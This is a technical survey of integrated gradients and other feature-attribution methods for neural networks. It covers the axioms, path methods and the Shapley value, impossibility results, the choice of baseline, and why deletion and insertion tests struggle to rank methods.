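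The condition on the path can fail in practice. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Software returns numbers anyway, usually by setting the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and on this line even integrated gradients then depends on the implementation. Computing the maximum as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives all the attribution to $x_2$, while computing it as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ gives it all to $x_1$.

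Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires such features to get equal attributions when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, each feature must get one half.

### Path methods and cost sharing

Any reasonably smooth path $\gamma$ from baseline to input yields attributions that satisfy completeness:

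$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

For the function $x_1x_2$, a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise. Reversing the order swaps the attributions. A path that treats the two inputs symmetrically, such as the straight line, attributes one half to each.

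Economists used these methods before they were applied to neural networks. Suppose several towns share a water system, and $F(x)$ is the cost of supplying the amounts $x_i$ that they demand. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method that scales up all demands together from zero and charges each town, per unit, its average marginal cost along the way. This is integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues restate a general theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. In his setting, a rule for sharing costs satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of path methods with monotone paths, along which no demand ever decreases.

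The ordinary Shapley value is another average of this kind. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it differs from integrated gradients for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. When features switch one at a time, the minimum stays at 0 until both have switched, so the last feature to switch gets all the credit. Each feature is last in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

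Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The answers fit different questions. Raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the output, while raising $x_2$ would not. But resetting *either* feature to zero would reduce the output to zero, so the output depends on $x_2$ even though its attribution is zero.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so going through them in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. Many of those runs use inputs that combine pixels from the picture and the baseline in ways unlike anything in the training data.

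### The uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

The 2017 case for integrated gradients as the only acceptable method had three premises:

1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. By Friedman's theorem, only path methods satisfy all four.
3. Among path methods, only the straight path preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy all these axioms. They preferred integrated gradients to the Shapley value largely because it needs far less computation.

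Friedman's theorem, however, does not carry over to neural networks. It assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature grows. Lundstrom and colleagues take $F = x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$, and a path that goes through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. On this path, $x_1$ receives an attribution of 1 as it rises while $x_2$ is 1, and $x_2$ receives −1 as it falls back to zero. These attributions are nonzero although $x_2$ is zero in both baseline and input and the output is the same at both points. This method satisfies all four axioms of the first premise, but no average of monotone paths can produce it, because such paths never give a negative attribution when the function never falls as a feature grows.

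The detour is still a path, but it isn't monotone, and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the four axioms also admit methods that use no paths. They repair the premise by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. For a smooth function, one can then add a linear function steep enough to make the total rise everywhere, apply Friedman's theorem to the total, and use linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions.

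The third premise fails because the symmetry axiom does not apply when the two features have different values. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight wherever the axiom applies and curved elsewhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simpler path of this kind. With a zero baseline, it moves feature $i$ along $x_i t^{x_i^2}$. For the function $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 0.5)$, this path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.25.

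Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and would not abandon straight lines without justification. But researchers have proposed other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise. Its proof that symmetric features get equal attributions requires only that their values stay equal along the path. However, a method whose path depends on the model may violate linearity.

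### Four repaired characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four theorems that do single out integrated gradients, each by adding something to the familiar axioms. "Positivity" in the table is short for non-decreasing positivity. Unit invariance, which they call affine scale invariance, means the attributions stay the same if you change a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the model to match.

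| What singles out integrated gradients | What it requires | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry with unit invariance | Equal treatment of interchangeable features, whatever the units | Linearity, dummy, completeness, positivity, and a single path |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, positivity, unit invariance |
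| Symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's gradient is everywhere at least as large as another's, so is its attribution per unit of change | Linearity, dummy, completeness; for ReLU networks also positivity, or a version of the condition that does not need gradients |
| Rule for products | Credit for $x_1^a x_2^b$, measured from the baseline, splits in the ratio $a:b$ | Attributions for a function's Taylor approximations approach those for the function |

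In the first theorem, unit invariance gives the path the same shape for every input. Symmetry makes the path straight when all features go from 0 to 1, so it must be straight for every input. The Shapley value also satisfies both conditions, and the theorem excludes it only by requiring a single path.

Each of the other theorems has a condition that the Shapley value violates. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, proportionality requires attributions of 16 and 48, but the Shapley values are 19 and 45. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, the rule for products gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much as $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives them equal amounts. The theorem about products covers only functions without kinks. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that attributions for smoothed versions of a ReLU network approach its integrated gradients if the straight path avoids the kinks almost everywhere.

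The theorems are sound, but anyone who prefers the Shapley value can reject the added condition. Proportionality makes sense for dollars in a joint investment, but less so for a fruit's weight and sugar content, which nobody would add together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is unlikely to be a single best method, and suggest using integrated gradients where its defining conditions fit the application.

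### Changing the axes, and the case against completeness

Another argument for the straight path comes from work on hidden layers, where the activations form a vector and the choice of axes is often arbitrary. A rotation can always align one axis with the line from baseline to input. Only the coordinate on that axis then differs between baseline and input, so it should get all of the attribution.

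Suppose two features both go from 0 to 1, and describe them by $s = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $r = (x_1 - x_2)/2$. Now $s$ goes from 0 to 1, and $r$ is 0 at both ends. For the function $s(1 - r^2)$, integration by parts shows that a path gives $r$ an attribution of

$$\int r^2\,ds$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ never decrease along the path, neither does $s$, so the integral cannot be negative. It is zero only if $r$ stays at zero along the whole path, which makes the path straight. The path that raises $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives $r$ an attribution of $1/12$. Averaging over paths cannot cancel a positive value, because no path gives a negative one, so the condition also excludes the Shapley value.

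As it stands, the argument starts from averages of monotone paths, so it needs positivity, as does the repaired version of Friedman's theorem. It is also most convincing when the axes are arbitrary. Pixels and table columns have their own meanings, and few people want attributions for a combined feature such as a mixture of weight and sugar.

Some interpretability researchers reject completeness. They doubt that attributions need to add up to anything, or that any sensible method can make them do so, and they see no reason to care about the gradient at a baseline far from the actual input. Defenders reply, with some hesitation, that numbers without a fixed total are hardly attributions at all. This is a reason to want *some* fixed total, but it does not show that the total should be the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at a baseline. The defenders themselves give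 up completeness when they combine attributions over many inputs, because they take a root mean square, which does not preserve it.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from methods satisfying completeness and linearity cannot, in general, be read as predictions about small changes to the input, though people often read them this way. A positive attribution for income does not guarantee that a slightly higher income would help a loan application, and a zero for a watermark does not guarantee that the model ignores it.

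Integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond differently to small changes near the input. Suppose two models take a single feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. One outputs $x$ everywhere. The other outputs $1.5x$ up to $x = 0.8$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But near the input, increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A third model could be flat around the input and still give the feature an attribution of 1. Models that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions.

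The theorem covers any rule that looks at a feature's attribution and decides between two ways in which the output might respond to that feature nearby, such as rising and falling. The rate of correct detections that such a rule can guarantee is never higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so its guarantee is no better than a coin toss's. There are two main assumptions:

- The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. A black image or a row of zeros usually does.
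- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do predict the effect of small changes.

Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, but a rule based on them can always determine whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. A rule based on integrated gradients or the Shapley value cannot, because completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, and most of that is irrelevant to its behaviour near the input.

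The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in a class, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of simple one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost all cases. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

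The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel changed by at most a tenth of its range, and people usually read heat maps by region. The tabular result is harder to dismiss, since a column such as income is the kind of feature people ask about.

The attributions are still correct as measures of the change between baseline and input. In the example, the attribution is 1 and the output rose by 1. For questions about nearby changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs, which can take a lot of computation. In their ten-pixel example, testing whether 5% changes can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

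*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that it would be unsurprising if attributions failed on complicated models. Its own theorems show that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. Grouping may help with correlated features, but it is unlikely to avoid the earlier theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues extend to arbitrary groups.

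*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only that equally good models can differ in which of the correlated features matters more.

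## The baseline and what it stands for

The axioms leave the choice of baseline open. Completeness holds whether the baseline is a black image, a white one or an unrelated photograph, though the sum of the attributions changes with the baseline. Most users choose a baseline to represent the absence of the input's features, a property that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls missingness. Choosing a black baseline therefore treats black pixels as carrying no information.

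In cost sharing, absence has a clear meaning, because a town that stays out of the water system demands no water. But a network needs a number for every feature, and any number that could stand for "absent" is also a value that a real input can have. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to earlier work by Ancona and colleagues.

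### Why a feature at its baseline value gets nothing

Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula, a feature at its baseline value always gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues knew this and considered it correct, since a missing feature should get no credit. With a black baseline, however, the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph also get zero, even though they aren't missing and the network may recognize the animal by them.

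A poor choice of baseline can make attributions misleading for medical data, as an example from Sturmfels and colleagues about blood sugar shows. Suppose a model's risk score is $(s - 5)^2$, where $s$ is blood sugar in millimoles per litre and 5 is healthy. With a single feature, the attribution is the change in the score between the baseline and the reading. From a baseline of 0, a reading of 0 gets an attribution of 0, although it would be fatal. A reading of 10, which is far too high, also gets 0, because the score is 25 at both the baseline and the reading. Of these three readings, only the healthy one gets a nonzero attribution, −25. From a baseline of 5, the readings 0, 5 and 10 get 25, 0 and 25, as a doctor would expect.

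The right baseline depends on the question, so the healthy value isn't always the right choice. In the toy fruit classifier, a fruit with weight $x_1 = 1.1$ and sugar $x_2 = 1.5$ has an apple logit of $2x_1 + x_2 = 3.7$. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions explain why the logit is 3.7 rather than 0, and weight gets 2.2 and sugar 1.5. With the typical fruit, $(1, 1)$, as the baseline, they explain why it is 3.7 rather than 3, and sugar gets more than weight, 0.5 against 0.2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers it an advantage of an explicit baseline that it makes the question clear.

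### Constant colours, extremes and blurs

The most common baseline for images is a single constant colour, usually black, which is meant to represent missing input. Pixels of that colour receive no attribution, even when they belong to the object being classified. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects, such as polar bears.

An all-zero baseline isn't always a black image. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the pixels reach the network, so an input of zeros is a dull grey. Tabular data has the same problem, since a temperature of zero is one state in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Unit invariance only helps if one converts the baseline along with the data, which doesn't happen if one always sets the baseline to zero.

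For text, the candidates include an embedding of zeros, the embedding of a special mask or padding token, and the average embedding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared the outputs that all four baselines produced in a classifier that detects agency in texts, using texts of different lengths. Zeros did better than mask tokens throughout. On long texts, padding tokens produced high outputs and the average embedding produced the highest. This comparison tests whether the output is neutral at the baseline, not whether a row of zeros resembles a text without its words.

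The maximum-distance baseline avoids the blind spot by setting each pixel to whichever end of the brightness scale is farther from its original value. Every pixel then changes by at least half the range, so none gets zero attribution just because it matches the baseline. The result looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, with the outlines still visible. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original and so no longer represents a lack of information. It also treats similar greys very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.49 starts from white and its neighbour at 0.51 starts from black. Because they change in opposite directions, their attributions have opposite signs if the network's gradients for them are equal.

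A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing information, because blurring removes shapes and textures but keeps the general distribution of light and colour. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who had used blurring to delete parts of an image. A blurred baseline treats fine detail as missing, so it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. In the middle of a large uniform patch, blurring changes almost nothing, so the attributions are close to zero. The blurred baseline therefore restores attribution to the edges of the killer whale, but not to the inside of its black back unless the blur is very wide.

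### Noise

A uniform-noise baseline draws every pixel at random from the whole valid range. It represents the absence of structure and gives no colour a special role. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses a similar idea for recordings of brain activity. Its baseline of zeros represents no signal, while its Gaussian noise baseline, which has the mean and variance of the training data, keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns in time.

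A single draw of noise also has blind spots, but they are scattered across the image. A uniform draw has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of a pixel of medium brightness, so about a tenth of such pixels happen to get a very small factor (the difference between pixel and baseline), and the heat map looks speckled. Averaging the attributions over many draws removes the speckle.

The baseline can also be the image itself with Gaussian noise added. Sturmfels and colleagues show that averaging over such baselines comes close to SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of an image. They suspect that both methods produce smooth maps because adding noise to each pixel independently breaks the correlations between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on a single pixel from a group that carries the same information.

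Noise centred on the input has a more basic problem. For a linear output with weights $w_i$, the attribution from any one baseline is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If the baselines scatter evenly around $x$, this averages to zero for every feature, including the decisive ones. For a curved output the average is generally not zero, but it reflects the curvature. With $F(x) = x^2$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average attribution is $-\sigma^2$, whatever $x$ is. Heat maps made this way don't divide up the evidence for a class as those from a distant baseline do, though they may look sensible.

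### The training mean and expected gradients

A training-mean baseline represents average feature values rather than absent features. For images, it can be a single average colour or a full average image, and for tables it is the average of each column. Morasso and colleagues cite a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which mean baselines gave better results than zero baselines, whose results were poor and unreliable.

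An average used as the baseline may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this concern after testing integrated gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose states circle two separate lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables appeared unimportant near the centre. The formula alone would produce that result, because every variable is close to its baseline there.

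If the training mean never occurs in the data, using it as the baseline can also give a nonzero attribution to a feature that makes no difference to the output among real inputs. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the training data and 1 in the other half, and the output is the feature's square. The output is 1 for every real input, but an input of 1 gets an attribution of 1 when the baseline is the training mean of 0.

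Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, averages over actual training samples instead of averaging the samples first:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$D$ is the distribution of the training data. In practice, the software draws a training sample $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at that point on the line from $x'$ to the input, multiplies it by the feature's change along the line, and averages the results over $k$ such draws. This average approximates both the integral over $\alpha$ and the average over baselines, so the software doesn't need to compute a full integral for each baseline.

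This treats a feature as absent when its value is unknown and could be that of any training example. In the squared feature's case, the input 1 now gets an attribution of 0, as it should. Completeness survives in the form

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[F(x')]$$

so the attributions explain why the output differs from the model's average output. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ as equally likely baselines, they are 2.5 and 3, which add up to 6 minus 0.5. With the same number of gradients, the sum is less accurate than for a single baseline, because the samples vary as well as the positions.

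Expected gradients reduces the blind spot but doesn't remove it. For a linear output, the attribution averaged over baselines is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's training mean. This is the same as the attribution from the mean baseline, so a fruit of average weight still gets zero attribution for its weight. The two methods differ only when the model is nonlinear.

Another weakness is that the lines between samples pass through kinds of images the network never trained on. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a leopard and one of a bus is a double exposure of the two. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, also report that expected gradients often gives too much weight to irrelevant background. This is plausibly because backgrounds vary widely between photographs, so $x_i - x'_i$ is large there too.

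*FRInGe* (2026) lists other ways to reduce dependence on a single baseline, such as building a set of baselines that imitates the coalitions of the Shapley value, or weighting the candidate baselines. Each requires the user to choose a distribution or a weighting rule instead of a baseline.

### Baselines near the input

Yang and colleagues think that the training set as a whole is too broad a reference. They start from weak dependence, a property that Srinivas and Fleuret proposed in 2019. An attribution has it if the input affects the attribution only by determining which of a ReLU network's linear pieces applies. Integrated gradients lacks this property, as their example shows:

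$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a zero baseline, the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ gets attributions of 2.5 for $x_1$ and 3.5 for $x_2$, and $(4, 4)$ gets 10 and 6. Yang and colleagues call these results misleading because both inputs lie on the piece of the function where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. A baseline on the same piece, equally far below the input in both features, gives attributions in the ratio 3:1 for both inputs.

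Local path integration tries to find such baselines in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect their logits.
2. Group the logits into a few clusters, which serve as neighbourhoods.
3. Divide each neighbourhood into smaller clusters, and keep the image nearest the centre of each as a representative, weighted by the cluster's share of the images.
4. For a new input, find its neighbourhood and compute expected gradients with the representatives as baselines.

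The example is weaker than it looks. The output at $(1.5, 1.5)$ is 6, and 4 of that had accumulated by the time the path reached $(1, 1)$, mostly through $x_2$. The attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 correctly account for the whole rise from zero. A ratio of 3:1 describes the effect of small changes near the input, which plain gradients already measure. Moreover, on a single linear piece, each feature's attribution is its gradient times its distance from the baseline. If the output is flat around the input, a baseline on the same flat piece gives every feature an attribution of zero, which is the saturation problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve.

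The ratio also depends on the baseline's exact position. With a baseline of $(1.2, 1.4)$, on the same piece as $(1.5, 1.5)$, the attributions are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9:1.

The method that Yang and colleagues tested is much less local than their theory. They divided ImageNet into nine neighbourhoods for one network and seven for the other. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so each neighbourhood covers more than a hundred on average, and surely an enormous number of linear pieces. Local path integration is best understood as expected gradients with more similar photographs as baselines. It explains why the output differs from that of broadly similar images, which is a reasonable thing to explain, and the large neighbourhoods probably protect it from saturation.

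### Baselines with a neutral prediction

The baselines so far define absence by what the input looks like. One can instead define it by the model's prediction, and start the path at an input for which the model gives every class the same probability.

For two classes, Morasso and colleagues define the best baseline as the point closest to the input that has a probability of one half for each class and lies within the training data's distribution. Their search for candidates starts from a sample and moves towards a random example of the less likely class, taking smaller steps as the probability nears one half and reversing when it overshoots. On synthetic data, including simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, the search found points on the decision boundary, and its results agreed with those of two existing tools where those tools worked. The resulting attributions were all positive, which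 the researchers see as an advantage because a random baseline gave a confusing mix of positive and negative attributions.

The linear score $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$, which separates "apple" from "not apple" at zero, shows where these positive signs come from. Here $x_1$ is the fruit's weight and $x_2$ its sugar. The shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient. Multiplying by the coefficient again makes the attribution proportional to the coefficient *squared*, which can't be negative. A light and very sweet fruit, $(0.6, 2)$, scores 1.2, and so does a heavy and bland one, $(1.4, 0.4)$. Both get attributions of 0.96 for weight and 0.24 for sugar, although they qualify as apples for opposite reasons. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, the model's coefficients determine how the total is divided between the features, and the individual fruit affects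 only the total.

Ludger Hentschel's proposal of June 2026 avoids this by averaging over all inputs at which the model gives its neutral prediction, instead of picking the nearest. A companion note on the Shapley value, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), argues that the question should determine the reference. If the question is why a model gives this output and not its unconditional prediction, the one it would give without knowing the features, the reference should consist of observed data near that prediction. Both papers are self-published and by a single author, so the case rests on the argument itself.

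The argument has some merit, because every path starts from the same output and the attributions therefore explain the same difference. With expected gradients, some baselines have higher outputs than the input and others have lower ones, so the attributions mix explanations of a rise with explanations of a fall. The averaging also shows that the two fruits get their scores for opposite reasons, which was hidden when the baseline was the nearest boundary point. Suppose that the features have a bell-shaped distribution around $(1, 1)$, where the score is 1. The fruits with a score of 1 then also average to $(1, 1)$. With these baselines, the light, sweet fruit gets −0.8 for weight and 1 for sugar, while the heavy, bland one gets 0.8 for weight and −0.6 for sugar.

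However, expected gradients and the plain training mean give the same numbers in this example. The attributions from expected gradients also already add up to the difference between the output and the model's average output, so wanting to answer Hentschel's question is not enough reason to choose his baseline. His proposal changes the attributions only if the model is nonlinear or the data are lopsided, and which way of dividing the difference among the inputs is better is then a matter of judgement.

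An input can also get a neutral prediction without missing any information. For example, a fruit's weight may be strong evidence for "apple" while its sugar content is equally strong evidence against it. The set of neutral inputs may also be nearly empty. A confident classifier for two equally common classes has an average probability of one half, but few inputs get a prediction near one half, and those that do are likely to be ambiguous or odd. Accepting inputs from a wider range of predictions gives more data but brings the method closer to expected gradients.

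*Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) presents a method that doesn't use a chosen baseline. The method perturbs the input in random directions, follows those that push the confidence in the predicted class towards zero, and weights the gradients along the resulting path by the drop in confidence. But the end point of the path still serves as a baseline, and nobody has inspected it.

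### Why experiments struggle to rank baselines

The usual test of an attribution is a deletion test. The experimenter removes the pixels with the highest attributions, a few percent at a time, and records how fast the output for the class falls. A fast fall is supposed to show that the pixels with high attributions are the ones that matter. An insertion test adds the top pixels to an empty image and records how fast the output rises. Both tests need a value for the missing pixels, and that value is itself a baseline.

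For a linear model the circularity is exact. Replacing feature $i$ with a value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the feature's integrated-gradients attribution from the baseline $r$. Removing features in order of these attributions therefore makes the output fall as fast as possible, so no other baseline can score better than the one the test uses. For the fruit at $(1.1, 1.5)$, weight ranked first under the zero baseline and sugar ranked first under the typical-fruit baseline. If the test sets removed features to zero, removing weight lowers the output by 2.2 and removing sugar lowers it by 1.5, so the zero baseline scores better. If the test sets them to 1, the drops are 0.2 and 0.5, so the typical fruit scores better.

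Real networks are not linear, so the advantage is only a tendency, but one experiment shows signs of it. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and replaced them with either a mean value or blurred pixels. Expected gradients over training data and the uniform-noise baseline did better than most other methods with both kinds of replacement. The blurred baseline matched them when the replacement pixels were blurred. Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether the uniform-noise baseline would do better still if the replacement pixels were uniform noise.

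Another test removed a whole box around the centre of each heat map, since a single missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. All baselines then performed about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions. Random attributions did nearly as well because the centre of a random map is near the middle of the photograph, where the objects tend to be.

Deleting pixels also creates images unlike any in the training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of information or just the strangeness of the image. Yang and colleagues try to reduce this problem with DiffID, the difference between the insertion and deletion results, on the theory that strangeness affects both and partly cancels out. They also fill removed pixels with the mean to avoid the sharp edges that black pixels would introduce. This makes the test less disruptive but doesn't remove the circularity.

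Yang and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used 20 gradients per image for each integrated method except adversarial gradient integration, which they limited to 20 steps. That method starts its path from an image altered to change the prediction. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
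|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local path integration leads in three columns, though its margin over expected gradients in the deletion tests is tiny. In the last column, the plain gradient is far ahead and integrated gradients does worse than random, which contradicts the paper's claim that local path integration consistently outperforms the other methods. The same two figures, 0.175 and 0.425, also appear in the VGG-16 columns, so they may be copying errors. If they are correct, insertion and deletion tests give opposite results for integrated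 gradients on ResNet-34.

Local path integration's advantage over expected gradients is partly speed. It did better with 5 samples than expected gradients did with 20, but expected gradients improved with more samples. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger random sample is more likely to include some images from the input's own neighbourhood.

A comparison from 2026 shows how much the baseline matters to such rankings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a new path and compares it with the straight line and with guided integrated gradients, whose path adapts to the model. These are the DiffID scores for 500 ImageNet images on ResNet-18, where higher is better:

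| Path | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the default zero baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as the straight line. With a blurred baseline, the difference shrinks to 0.01, and the straight line scores higher than the guided path. The paper presents this as evidence that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline, which is fair. But it also means that when a new method is compared with integrated gradients using a zero baseline, most of the measured difference may be due to the weakness of that baseline.

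Anh (2025) proposes a method for choosing baselines separately for each input. It scores several candidates, discards the poor ones and gives the rest different weights. This saves computation and avoids some obvious failures. But any such score depends on a criterion for a good explanation, and a criterion that works by removing features is circular, because choosing what to replace those features with is itself a choice of baseline.

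Images with pixels removed can look unfamiliar to a network trained on intact ones. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the new network isn't the one the attributions were supposed to explain. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of two strongly correlated features. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that feature, yet removing it barely hurts the retrained model, which learns to use the other feature instead. The correct attribution therefore appears to have failed.

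Planting a known answer in the data avoids some of these problems. Sturmfels and colleagues used a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digit instead and produced a more convincing picture. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would fail this test on every 0, because the corner is black and so matches the baseline.

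## What the size of an attribution says about confidence

By completeness, the attributions for a logit add up to that logit minus its value at the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the amount subtracted is the same for every input with the same predicted class. If the "leopard" logit is 0.3 for a black image, the attributions for any leopard photograph add up to its "leopard" logit minus 0.3. Ranking the photographs by this sum therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the logit, which can be computed in a single pass through the network.

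The sum of a logit's attributions can be a worse confidence score than softmax, because it leaves out the other logits. A logit of 4 means a probability of 98% if the only other logit is 0, but 50% if the other one is also 4. Attributing the probability instead makes the sum equal to the softmax confidence minus a constant. If the baseline varies with the input, as a blurred copy does, the sum also depends on the network's output for that baseline, but a second pass through the network gives that output without any gradients.

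This applies to all path methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists integrated gradients and its main variants, and all of them preserve completeness, whatever path or baseline they use. If attributions contain any further information about confidence, it must be in their absolute sizes, their spread over the features, or how altering those features changes the prediction.

### Cancellation and spread

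Suppose two inputs get the attributions (3, 1, 0) and (6, −3, 1). Both sets add up to 4, but their absolute values add up to 4 and 10, respectively. The second absolute total is larger because the positive and negative attributions in that set partly cancel in the ordinary sum.

The usual measure of spread is the entropy of the shares $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$. Here the shares are (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with entropies of 0.56 and 0.90. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) introduced this entropy to measure how complex an explanation is, on the grounds that people struggle with explanations that involve every feature. It was not meant to measure confidence, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that it may not even match what people mean by complexity.

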